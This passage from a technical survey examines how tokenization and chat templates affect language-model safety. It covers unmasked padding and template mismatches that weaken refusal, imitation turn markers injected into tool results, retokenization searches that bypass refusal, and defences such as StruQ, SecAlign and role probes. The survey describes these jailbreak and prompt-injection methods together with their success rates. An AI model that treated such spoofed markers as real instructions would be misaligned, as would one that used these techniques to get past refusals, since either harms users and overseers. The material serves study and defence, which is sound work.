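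Displacing the opening of a reply matters because much of refusal training acts on its first few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models and found that their predictions differed mostly in those tokens. Forcing a base model to begin with a refusal phrase made it look considerably safer, without any safety training.

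*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, by Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), gives more direct evidence that a model learns from its training data what should follow an opening. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of Olmo-3-7B's training data, where "Okay" often introduced a chain of reasoning. When they made the retrained model start its replies with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. They also found that different openings led to different patterns of refusal and compliance. These were base models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a chat model.

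In models that reason before they answer, the decision to refuse may be less concentrated at a single point. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the content of the reasoning affects whether such a model refuses. This gives the model a chance to recover after a bad start, but testers can't assume that it will.

Lin and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, which tends to overstate how well attacks work. They checked ten replies from each of the eight models by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 74 of the 80. The errors included refusals in other languages, gibberish and harmless text, such as a fake news report that the moon had landed on the White House. Characters other than the space produced gibberish more often, so their rates are less reliable. Errors of this size cannot explain Vicuna's rise from 3% to 100%,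 but they could explain MPT's rise from 15% to 21%.

### Other template errors

A developer who switches to a new model but keeps the old template makes a larger version of the same mistake. Most of the models that Lin and colleagues tested gave more harmful replies with another model's template, though Mistral was an exception. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) also found that models from several developers were less likely to refuse harmful requests when the input departed from the format used in training. Training the models on such inputs largely fixed the weakness but made them noticeably worse at other tasks.

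Padding can cause a similar failure. A server that processes several prompts at once adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. It also supplies a mask that makes the model ignore the padding. If the mask is missing or wrong, the model processes the padding as part of the input.

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, reproduced this error by putting up to 128 unmasked padding tokens in front of each prompt. Llama-3.1-8B still refused most of 200 harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but gave harmful replies to 77.5% of them with 128. A safety classifier graded the replies, so this result doesn't depend on detecting refusal phrases. Llama-2-7B's ordinary replies degraded into fragments of words, while the Gemma models wrote about as well as before. A server with this fault could behave normally on long prompts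 and fail on short ones in the same batch, because only the short ones receive padding. If a model refuses a request when it arrives alone but answers it in a batch, the mask is one of the first things to check.

### Text that looks like a special token

Special tokens mark the role of each piece of text, such as system, user, assistant or tool. The tool role covers outside material the model has fetched, for example a web page or an email. The model should treat this text as information and not follow instructions in it.

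The boundary depends on how the server encodes the text. Suppose a web page contains the characters that spell the marker for the start of a user's turn. The tokenizer can turn them into several ordinary tokens or into the reserved token that the template uses. A text log looks the same in both cases. If the tokenizer produces the reserved token, the model receives a real marker in the middle of untrusted text and may follow what comes after it as a new instruction.

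Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much the encoding of template markers matters. They took their test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool result contains an attacker's instruction. The instruction came with imitation template markers, which the researchers encoded either as reserved tokens or as ordinary ones. Ordinary encoding adds 7 to 33 tokens, so in the reserved condition they split other words in the tool result until both versions had the same length. A third version used plain labels such as "System:" instead of the markers. The table shows how often the model obeyed an instruction to use a harmful tool.

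| Model | Reserved tokens | Ordinary tokens | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

In the first three models, most of the effect came from the reserved token rather than its spelling. Splitting the other words made almost no difference, so the larger number of tokens does not explain the drop.

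Qwen3-8B could recognise the imitation from its spelling, apparently by reasoning about it. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the attack's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8% with ordinary tokens and rose slightly with reserved tokens. Reasoning may give a model a chance to return to refusing, but here it made the attack with ordinary tokens more successful.

The effect depends on the embedding at the marker's position. When Zhan and colleagues replaced it with the embedding of a different reserved token, the model obeyed about as often as before. When they instead used the average embedding of ordinary tokens, the rate in Llama-3.1 fell to 58.4%. In all three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned version gave reserved markers more weight. The researchers suggest that these tokens appear only at real turn boundaries during instruction tuning, so the model learns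 to treat them as a reliable sign that a new instruction is starting.

Correct encoding is not enough to protect current commercial models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put imitation user messages into tool results, with markers that reached the model as ordinary text. They compared how often each model carried out tasks requested by the real user and by the imitation. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the tasks for the user and 47.8% for the imitation. The figures were 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5, and 65.5% and 43.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. The first figure in each pair is the baseline, since the models declined many of these tasks even when the real user asked. The models gave the imitation roughly the authority of a user, which is a failure to track roles and not necessarily a failure of refusal training.

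These results seem to conflict with the large drops that Zhan and colleagues saw, possibly because the two teams tested different models and messages. Edelman and colleagues combined the markers with text in a user's style. In separate tests, some models relied more on structure and others more on content. Gemini 3.6 Flash was often fooled by imitation markers but hardly ever by misleading content, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, also found that models often infer a text's source from its style, even when the template labels the source correctly.

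### Keeping untrusted text out of the template

The first remedy is to encode untrusted text with special tokens disabled, so that no string in it can become a reserved token. Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option for this, which the developer has to apply to the message before adding the template. Otherwise, the option would also break up the template's own markers. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, this change accounts for the difference between the first two columns of the table.

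The option stops accidental markers and simple imitations, but not a determined attacker. It covers only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares as special. Many files list the markers around tool results as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, so these still pass through. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found this gap in 33 of the 67 distinct configurations, which cover 255 of the models. An attacker can also look for ordinary tokens that have a similar effect on the model. The best substitutes brought the attack's success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the rate without the defence.

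It can do even less for templates that have no reserved markers. DeepSeek-7B-Chat, for example, labels its turns with the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:" (*Know When To Fold 'Em*, 2026). A user can type these labels, and the tokenizer will encode them exactly as it encodes the template's own.

*StruQ* (2024) combines reserved markers with training. The markers separate the instruction, the data and the response, and a filter removes anything resembling them from the data. Together, encoding and filtering prevent the data from producing a real marker. *StruQ* then fine-tunes the model on examples with instructions hidden in the data, so that it learns what the markers mean and follows only the real instruction. In a comparison of different markers, a strong filter made all of them secure, but reserved tokens gave strong security without making the model less useful.

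Later methods, including SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, also train models to ignore instructions inside data. Zhan and colleagues suggest testing these models with the same text under both encodings to see whether the training has reduced the reserved token's effect or only taught the models to recognise familiar attacks.

Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist messages with misleading content. It learned to resist new examples of the same kind but remained fully vulnerable to imitations of Qwen's own markers. Training against imitation markers also gave no protection against misleading content. A developer who trains against one kind of message therefore has to test the model against both.

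Edelman and colleagues propose monitoring as a further safeguard. The server always knows the true role of each piece of text, so it can compare that with the role the model has inferred. They trained probes on conversations made of random tokens to read the inferred role from the model's activations. If the probe classifies part of a tool result as user text, the server can raise an alarm. On held-out tests, the probes separated clean conversations from successful imitations almost perfectly, with false alarm rates below 1%. The probes cannot detect cases where the model correctly recognises that an instruction came from a tool but follows it anyway.

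None of these measures corrects a faulty template. A developer can catch many such faults by printing the token IDs of a complete prompt and comparing them with those from the model's official template, especially at the end of the prompt. A text log is not enough, because a stray space or a wrongly encoded marker may not be visible in it. The template file also needs protection from tampering. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) recommends controlling who writes templates and where they come from, since a template has more influence over the model than the user's message does.

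### Repairing the end of a prompt

Token healing is the usual remedy for a prompt that ends inside a token. The program tokenizes the prompt, removes the last token and has the model generate a new one that must begin with the removed text. In "The sky is ", the last token is the space, and removing it allows the model to generate [_blue]. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) explains that going back one token is not always enough.

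The toy vocabulary from the first section shows why. The prompt "hu" becomes [h, u]. Token healing removes [u] and lets the model choose a token that begins with "u", such as [ug]. The result is [h, ug], which the tokenizer would never produce for "hug". To reach the canonical [hug], the program would have to remove both tokens, but the number of tokens to remove is not known in advance.

ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, lists all the canonical token sequences that cover the prompt and in which only the last token may extend beyond it. For "hu", these are [hug], [h, un] and [h, u]. It then samples one sequence in proportion to the model's probabilities. If these were 0.030, 0.008 and 0.002, it would choose [hug] 75% of the time, [h, un] 20% and [h, u] 5%. The model then continues as usual.

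The list stays short because only the last few characters of a prompt can be ambiguous. On average, the method processed 0.72 more tokens per prompt than ordinary sampling. It gives the same distribution over text as the original model, apart from the small probability the model assigns to non-canonical sequences.

Xu and colleagues compared both methods on their repetition task with Qwen3-32B. The table shows how often the model continued the text correctly.

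| Method | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15% | 16% | 5% |
| Token healing | 99% | 83% | 94% |
| ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Token healing is easier to implement and works well when only the last token is affected. ByteSampler is better for Chinese, compound words and code, where it is harder to predict how far to back up. Both methods fix the prediction at the end of a prompt, but neither gives the model information about who wrote the text. Neither study tested refusal, so it is unknown whether these methods would have restored Vicuna's refusals. The simplest repair for a stray space at the end of a template is to delete it.

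## Locating the failure inside the network

When a fragmented request gets an unsafe answer, the model may have failed to rebuild the broken words, or it may have rebuilt them and still not refused. Refusal rates don't show which of these happened or where in the network the failure occurred. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by reading the activations at each layer and by changing them to see how the output responds.

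The models in these experiments are transformers, which pass tokens through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that starts as the token's embedding. Attention can't bring in information from later positions, so the last fragment of a word is the first position where the model can combine all the fragments.

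### Rebuilding a word from its fragments

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama-2-7B rebuilds a split word at its last token. They took words that normally have a single token, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five tokens, such as [ca, ts]. At each layer, they compared the residual stream at the last token with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. If the closest match was the token for the whole word, they counted the word as rebuilt. The share of words rebuilt rose after the fourth layer and peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. The model rebuilt 93.2% of the words in at least one layer.

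The last fragment matched the correctly spelled word less often when the researchers introduced typos by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. It matched about 40% of the time at the best layer, and 66% of the time in at least one layer. This is some evidence that unfamiliar spelling does harm beyond breaking the word into fragments, although the typos may also have produced different numbers of fragments than the random splits did.

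Many words have no token of their own, so they have no embedding to compare with. For these words, the researchers inserted the activation from the last fragment into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The model wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases, even though it had never received such an activation as input. But the researchers could not recover 22.6% of these words from any layer, so word recovery can fail even on canonical text.

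Attention weights indicate when the model combines the fragments of a word. In the first two or three layers, the second token of a two-token word attended heavily to the first token. This attention then fell by up to 90%. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found signs of this early step in a model's weights, without running the model on any text.

When a word is split into several tokens, feed-forward layers do much of the rebuilding. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into [eat, ing], identified the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, and deleted them. These outputs came from only about 5% of the layers, but deleting them reduced the rate of successful rebuilding from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had almost no effect.

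The deletion also damaged the model's use of the word. With a country's name split in two, Llama-2-7B named the capital correctly 88% of the time. Deleting random feed-forward outputs lowered this to 74%, and deleting those that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%. Because the random deletions show how much any deletion would hurt, the drop from 74% to 41% is a better estimate of how much the model depended on the rebuilt word than the full drop from 88%.

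### Why some splits fail

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined why a model rebuilds some split words and not others. They scored each split by comparing two activations near the end of Llama-2-7B, one at the split word's last fragment and one for the same word as a single token. A score of 1 means the two activations point in the same direction. The split [po, or] scored 0.91 and [err, or] only 0.48, although both end in the same token.

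They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to find out which parts of the model carry the relevant information. They copied the output of an early attention layer (layer 1, counting from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final activation 53% of the way towards the word from the other run. In pairs that shared their first token, such as [fo, lder] and [fo, od], copying the attention output had almost no effect (1%), but copying the same layer's feed-forward output moved the final activation 53% of the way. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last one.

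As a control, the researchers applied the attention patch to ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these phrases and 50.8% for split words on the same measure, so its effect is mostly specific to rebuilding words.

The two studies disagree about what the feed-forward layers do. Kaplan and colleagues describe them as retrieving words from an internal lexicon. When Busigin and Pinter gradually strengthened the feed-forward output, the score rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, which they take as evidence against the layers looking up a stored entry. But Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as a soft one that combines several vectors, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

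The timing differs too. One study found the main step near the start of the network, and the other found a peak around layer 15. This is probably because Busigin and Pinter tested when an activation contains enough information for later layers to finish the word, while Kaplan and colleagues tested when it resembles the finished word. In the twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested, the rebuilding took place within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. Even for words split into six pieces, it took only about the first fifth of the layers in Llama-2-7B.

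A model can misinterpret a word even when the split leaves most of it intact. Llama-2-7B predicted sensible continuations such as "technology" after [ad, vanced], but after [advance, d] it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. Such failures may help explain why Wolf and colleagues found that most cuts had little effect while a few had large ones, and that simple features of a token did little to predict which cuts had large effects.

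Early activations predict these failures well. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe, a simple classifier that runs on the activations, to tell successful splits from failed ones. In Llama-2-7B it scored 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in Wikipedia sentences, where 0.5 is chance. They used only the best and worst fifths of the splits, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. They also studied only words that have a single token, which leaves out many rare words and technical terms. A tester could use such a probe to find the words in a request that a model failed to rebuild, but the study did not examine whether those failures weaken refusal.

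### Recovering words from single characters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied the extreme case in which every character is a separate token. They gave three instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions in this form and checked which of the canonical tokens they could decode from the activations. At each layer ℓ, the recovery score is

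R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

T is the set of different canonical tokens in the question. P(ℓ) is the set of tokens that rank among the five best matches at any character position in layer ℓ. If a question has 20 different canonical tokens and 15 of them are in P(ℓ), the score is 0.75.

The best layer's score ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows each model's range over four benchmarks and how much accuracy the model lost when it received the questions as single characters.

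| Model | Best recovery score | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1–55.4% | 2.3–9.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9–71.2% | 30.8–35.8 points |

The score counts a token wherever it appears, even far from its own characters. A stricter version limited to each word's characters gave slightly lower scores but the same pattern. Longer tokens were generally harder to recover, especially for Qwen, which recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters. This could matter for refusal because many words that mark a request as harmful are long.

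A high recovery score does not guarantee good performance. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen on every benchmark but lost far more accuracy. Timing may partly explain this, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the others much later. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, models with stronger early recovery also lost less accuracy. But Yang and colleagues could not explain the differences between families. Mistral-7B recovered words about as well as Qwen2.5-7B, yet it lost 58.4 points on an easy science test where Qwen lost 2.3. Recovering the words may be necessary for a good answer, but other differences between the models clearly matter.

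To test whether the models use the recovered words, the researchers removed them from the residual stream:

h ← h − (h · w) w

Here h is the activation at one of the word's characters, and w is the direction associated with the whole word. If w has length 1, the formula removes exactly the part of h that points along w. The researchers applied it from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers and hardly at all when it started late. In Llama, removing just the small set of words recovered early caused most of the drop.

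A second intervention prevented the characters of each word from attending to one another but left attention between words intact. Blocking this attention from an early layer onwards also reduced accuracy much more than blocking it from a late one. Blocking it in only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models.

When asked for the capital of France with the question split into single characters, a model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. Blocking attention only among the six letters of "France" reduced this to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The top answers were still capital cities, but the model had lost most of the information about which country was meant.

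These interventions support a causal role for word recovery, but the evidence has two limitations. An intervention that starts earlier also changes more layers, so its larger effect may come partly from the amount of interference. Yang and colleagues also did not report a control that removed an unrelated direction, which would show how much damage any such removal does. Kaplan and colleagues compared their deletions with random ones, so their evidence is stronger on this point.

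### How far the end of the prompt moves

Even if a model recovers the words, a retokenized prompt may leave it in a different state when it begins its reply. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured this difference at the last token of the prompt:

x(ℓ) = h(ℓ, retokenized) − h(ℓ, canonical)

They averaged this displacement over many retokenizations and measured the length of the average in versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining, using programming problems as prompts. In most layers, the displacement shrank as training proceeded but did not disappear. The model had learned to treat different tokenizations of a text more alike, although its training did not explicitly require this.

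The final layer was the exception, because the displacement grew there. Typos produced the same pattern. In these measurements, the final layer differs from the one before it only by a normalisation step, which rescales the activation before the model predicts a token. A displacement of 2 in an activation of length 20 is a 10% change, while a displacement of 1 in an activation of length 5 is a 20% change. The displacement can therefore shrink before rescaling and grow after it without any new difference entering the network, so the growth does not necessarily mean that the final layer reverses the effect of the earlier ones.

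To account for activation length, Wolf and colleagues divided the squared displacement by the squared length of the canonical activation in the finished chat version of OLMo-2-7B. The table gives averages over 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

| Prompts | Tokenization | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Random | 0.358 | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.346 |
| Harmful | Random | 0.413 | 0.664 | 0.546 | 0.454 |
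| Harmful | After search | 0.391 | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.583 |

On this relative measure, the final layer does not stand out. The table also shows that random retokenization moved the activations for harmful prompts about twice as far as those for harmless ones at layer 16, a difference that programming prompts could not reveal. The two sets of prompts differ in style and subject, so harmfulness may not be the only reason. Searching for damaging tokenizations moved the activations about as far as random retokenization did at layers 8 and 16, but clearly further at layers 24 and 32.

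### Probing for refusal and topic

A large displacement does not show what information the model has lost, so Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on OLMo-2-7B's activations for canonical prompts. The refusal probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the topic probe assigns a harmful prompt to one of six topics, such as malware, fraud or weapons. Both use the final-layer activations at the last template token before the reply. The researchers tested the probes on 63 harmful prompts held out from training.

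| Tokenization | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 (63 prompts) | 0.762 (48 prompts) |
| Random, same depth as the attack | 0.603 (38 prompts) | 0.571 (36 prompts) |
| After search | 0.317 (20 prompts) | 0.587 (37 prompts) |

The middle row is the matched control. For each prompt, the researchers drew a random tokenization with as many added tokens as the attack had used. This control lets us split the drop from 1.000 to 0.317 into 0.397 from fragmentation of the same depth and 0.286, or 18 prompts, from the search's choice of particular boundaries.

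The topic probe's accuracy fell from 0.762 to 0.587 under attack, but the control, random retokenization of the same depth, lowered it just as much. The search therefore harmed the refusal signal without doing additional measurable harm to the topic.

However, random retokenization degraded the topic information. Always choosing the most common topic would give an accuracy of 0.35, and the probe's advantage over that baseline fell from 0.41 to 0.22. This loss of nearly half fits the large drop in OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on fragmented questions.

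The two lower topic figures differ by a single prompt, but with only 63 prompts, the test could easily miss a true difference of ten percentage points. The extra drop in the refusal probe is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wolf and colleagues also searched for token boundaries that would confuse the topic probe instead of weakening refusal. This worked on 36 of the 49 prompts whose topic the probe had originally identified, while the refusal probe still classified 90.5% of the 63 prompts as harmful. Each search mainly damaged the information it targeted, which suggests that the model represents topic and refusal at least partly separately. These figures predate the researchers' correction to OLMo's chat template and may change somewhat.

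### What the refusal probe leaves open

The refusal probe may have failed because the signal was gone or because it had moved to a different direction in the activations. Wolf and colleagues argue that the signal was gone, since a newly trained probe did no better on the original model. But they trained both probes on the same model's canonical activations, so the results should match whether the signal was gone or had moved. A probe trained on retokenized prompts would be a better test. If it could still separate harmful from harmless requests, the signal would be present in a form that the original probe could not detect.

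The probe's training labels also do not fully justify its name. It learned to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model refuses nearly all the harmful ones in their canonical form, so the labels cannot distinguish recognising harm from preparing to refuse. The probe also reads only the last template token, whereas Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the last token of the instruction. A drop at the template token could mean that the model no longer recognises the harm, or that it does but the signal does not reach that token.

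### Restoring refusal

A probe only reads activations, so Wolf and colleagues also changed them. They computed a refusal direction at layer 16 using the method of Arditi and colleagues. For the 80 attacked prompts that had produced an unsafe reply, they then added this direction to the activations from the end of the prompt onwards, at its normal strength for a harmful request.

The model now refused 78.7% of these prompts, and only 5.0% of the replies were unsafe. A random direction of the same length produced no refusals and left 92.5% of the replies unsafe, so merely disturbing the network does not explain the effect. The layers after layer 16 could evidently still produce a refusal when they received the right signal.

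The refusal rate also depended on the strength of the added direction. In a run made before the template correction, the model refused 15.0% of the attacked prompts at half strength, 76.1% at normal strength and all of them at double strength.

However, steering with the direction at normal strength also made the model refuse 55.0% of harmless prompts. Because the direction pushes the model towards refusal whatever the request, the experiment does not show that the model still recognised the attacked requests as harmful. Steering is also a poor repair, since a model that refused over half of ordinary requests would be of little use.

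### Early repair and late failure

Li and colleagues used activation patching to locate the disrupted refusal signal for misspelled requests in roughly the last 30% of the layers. In a 32-layer network, these are about layers 23 to 32, well after the layers that do most of the word rebuilding.

The displacements in OLMo-2-7B suggest a similar region, because the extra displacement caused by the search was clear at layer 24 but not at layer 16. The agreement is more informative because the two teams used different models, methods and ways of altering the text.

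At least part of the failure probably starts in the middle of the network. In OLMo-2-7B, random retokenization had already moved harmful prompts much further than harmless ones by layer 16, and the refusal direction that restored refusal comes from the same layer. Patching near the output can show where a difference affects the reply without showing where it arose. For example, copying the full activation at the last position of the final layer restores the original next-token prediction by construction, whatever caused the failure.

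The results suggest that the early layers may rebuild many of the fragmented words, but that the signal reaching the later layers is too weak to cause a refusal. The evidence for early word recovery is strong, because several teams found it in many models and confirmed it by intervening in the network. The link between word recovery and refusal is much less certain, because the studies of word recovery used harmless text and the studies of refusal did not measure which words the model had rebuilt.

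A direct test would measure word recovery and refusal on the same harmful requests. If the model refuses when it recovers the safety-related words and complies when it does not, incomplete recovery is a likely cause. If it recovers those words equally well whether it refuses or complies, the failure must come later. The test should also include a harmfulness probe at the last token of the instruction, to check whether the model has combined the recovered words into a request it recognises as harmful.

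It is also unclear how widely the results on refusal apply. Wolf and colleagues ran their probes and steering only on OLMo-2-7B, which understands fragmented text worse than many other models. In a model that understands such text well, the topic probe might work better while the refusal probe still fails, or both might work. The experiments require access to a model's activations, so for closed models, only the developers can repeat them.

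## Comparing models with human readers

Comparing models with people can help separate problems of tokenization from problems of language, without access to the model's activations. People have no fixed vocabulary of subword tokens, so when they misread the same sentence as a model, the cause may be something other than tokenization. If only models misread it, tokenization is a possible cause, but so is anything else that models have and people lack, including refusal training.

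People and models can struggle with the same text for different reasons. Comparing which versions of the text give each the most trouble is therefore more informative than asking only whether both struggle.

### English without spaces

Rayner, Fischer and Pollatsek (1998) recorded people's eye movements as they read English with and without the spaces between words. Removing the spaces slows reading by about 40% to 70%, according to the research summarised in *Reading without spaces*. Readers' eyes move forward in shorter jumps, rest longer on each spot and go back more often. The difference in viewing time between rare and common words also grows, which suggests that missing spaces make it harder to recognise words as well as to aim the eyes.

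*Reading unspaced text* reports a smaller effect, a modest slowdown with no loss of comprehension and no increase in the share of backward eye movements. Readers may compensate by using the rest of the sentence. *Reading without spaces revisited* compared grammatical sentences with shuffled versions of the same words, and found that sentence structure was more helpful for identifying words when the spaces were missing.

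Removing spaces is only loosely comparable to retokenization. It changes the text, so a tokenizer would produce a different canonical sequence. It also removes boundaries, whereas retokenization puts them in unusual places.

### Chinese with added boundaries

Chinese provides a closer counterpart because its writing has no spaces between words. Readers have to group the characters into words themselves, and the grouping affects the meaning. *Reading fluency and word segmentation agreement* gives the example of 教, which can mean "to teach" or "religion" depending on the word it belongs to. An experimenter can add boundaries to a Chinese sentence without changing any characters.

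Bai and colleagues (2008) presented Chinese sentences in four formats. English has to lose its spaces to show the equivalent:

| Format | English equivalent |
|---|---|
| Normal, no boundaries marked | thedogchasedacat |
| Spaces between words | the dog chased a cat |
| Spaces in the wrong places | th edo gcha seda cat |
| A space after every character | t h e d o g c h a s e d a c a t |

*A corpus of Chinese word segmentation agreement* reports that people read the wrongly spaced sentences more slowly than the normal or correctly spaced ones, and that correct spacing brought no benefit over normal text. Spacing out every character also slowed them down. Spaces make a sentence longer, which could itself affect reading, so Bai and colleagues ran a second experiment that marked the same groups with highlighting. It led to the same conclusion, that readers rely mainly on words and not on single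 characters. Ghosh and Jyothi faced a similar problem with length when they compared retokenized prompts of nearly canonical length.

Later studies agree more on the harm of wrong word boundaries than on the benefit of correct ones. Oralova and Kuperman (2021), in *Effects of Spacing on Sentence Reading in Chinese*, found that people took the same time to read a sentence with or without spaces between words, although they looked at each word for less time with spaces. *Printing words in alternating colors facilitates eye movements* found that marking boundaries with colour helped readers when the marking was correct and hindered them when it was wrong. Both effects were stronger in older adults. The benefit of spaces also depends on the script. According to the review in *Eye movements of second language learners*, added spaces help readers of Thai and of Japanese in a syllabic script, but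 not readers of Japanese that contains Chinese characters. Skilled readers who already see where the words end probably gain little from spaces.

So misleading boundaries can make reading harder for people too, even though they have no tokenizer. A model's poorer understanding of retokenized text is not by itself a sign of a defect unique to machines.

Unlike a model, a human reader can ignore the colours and look at the characters. The model receives only token IDs and has to infer the spelling from what it learned about each token.

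Human readers and models also differ in which boundaries are out of place. For Chinese readers, a boundary is wrong if it cuts through a word, while for a model, a boundary is unusual if the tokenizer would not have put it there. Xu and colleagues found that tokenizers often don't follow Chinese word boundaries, so the canonical tokenization somewhat resembles the wrongly spaced condition. Models still process it well because they were trained on it.

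One could test this by retokenizing Chinese text so that no token crosses a word boundary. The models' accuracy should improve if they depend on words as readers do, and fall if they depend on familiar token sequences.

### Jumbled and replaced letters

A popular internet text claimed that people can easily read words with jumbled letters, and credited the finding to a Cambridge study that never took place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested the claim on 30 students, who read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers swapped letters in about 40% of the words. The table shows the students' reading speed and the average time their eyes rested on one spot.

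| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Change in speed | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | 236 ms |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | −11% | 244 ms |
| At the end | problme | 189 | −26% | 246 ms |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | −36% | 259 ms |

The students still answered comprehension questions accurately, although half said they had not understood a few words. Jumbling probably hinders reading more than these figures suggest, since most words in each sentence were intact. However, readers often don't notice jumbled letters, according to a page by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge.

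Replacing letters hinders reading far more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when two letters inside a word were replaced with similar-looking ones ("pncblem"), tripled when the new letters looked different ("prkylem") and quadrupled when different-looking letters came at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also suffered, except when the new letters looked similar. A swap keeps all the letters of the word, which makes the word easier to work out.

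Unlike people, models don't seem to handle swapped letters better than replaced ones. In the main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, swapping adjacent letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on maths problems more than replacing letters with their keyboard neighbours did. Tokenization could explain this difference between models and people, since a tokenizer may produce unfamiliar fragments whether letters are swapped or replaced. But some of the swaps changed numbers in the maths problems, and in a smaller test on a Llama model, replacements lowered accuracy more than swaps did. The human studies also measured reading time on ordinary sentences, not accuracy on maths problems. The contrast is therefore only a reason to test people and models on the same sentences, with both swapped and replaced letters.

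*Word Form Matters* (2025) reviews earlier tests in which GPT-4 and other advanced models accurately reconstructed heavily scrambled words. Most of these tests compared only inputs with outputs, so they don't show whether the models recovered the words the way people do.

### How people divide words

People have no subword vocabulary, but they seem to divide written words into parts. Rastle, Davis and New (2004) showed people a word too briefly for them to notice it, then measured how quickly they recognised a second word. Seeing "cleaner" made people faster to recognise "clean". Seeing "corner" sped up recognition of "corn" by about as much, though their meanings are unrelated. "Brothel" did not speed up recognition of "broth" in the same way, probably because "-el", unlike "-er", is not an ending that English normally adds to words.

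This suggests that people first divide a word wherever it appears to have a familiar ending, and use its meaning only later. Tokenization can also split a word without regard to its meaning. But a person who briefly treats "corner" as "corn" plus "-er" normally still ends up with the right word. The studies of word recovery found that models make a similar correction in their early layers, though it failed for some splits.

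People and models differ in which divisions cause trouble. Rayner and colleagues report that jumbling letters across the boundary between two meaningful parts of a word makes it harder to read than jumbling them within one part, so "susnhine" is harder than "sunhsine". Splitting a word at such a boundary did not always help Llama-2-7B. In tests by Busigin and Pinter, it misread [advance, d] but understood [ad, vanced], so its understanding evidently depended on something other than whether the pieces made sense to a person.

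Models also differ from people in how they respond to pseudowords, which are strings that look like words but aren't. People are influenced by parts of a pseudoword that resemble real words and carry some of their meaning. Models show little sensitivity to these parts, according to *Pseudowords as probes* (2026). A tokenizer usually breaks a pseudoword into several fragments, which may not match the parts that people respond to.

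The lexical decision task, in which a person or model has to tell real words from invented ones, is the clearest case of a difficulty caused by tokenization. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compared models that read subword tokens with models that read single characters. The character models learned the task quickly and did it well. Subword models of all sizes did much worse when they saw the words in isolation, and caught up only when the words appeared in sentences. Most adults find the task easy in their own language, so neither people nor character models share this weakness. Because the character models were trained on characters from the start, the result doesn't imply that splitting a prompt into characters would help a subword model, and the tests by Zheng and colleagues show that it usually makes performance worse.

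Some researchers use the same task to judge whether a tokenizer splits words in a humanlike way. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) describes a measure called chunkability:

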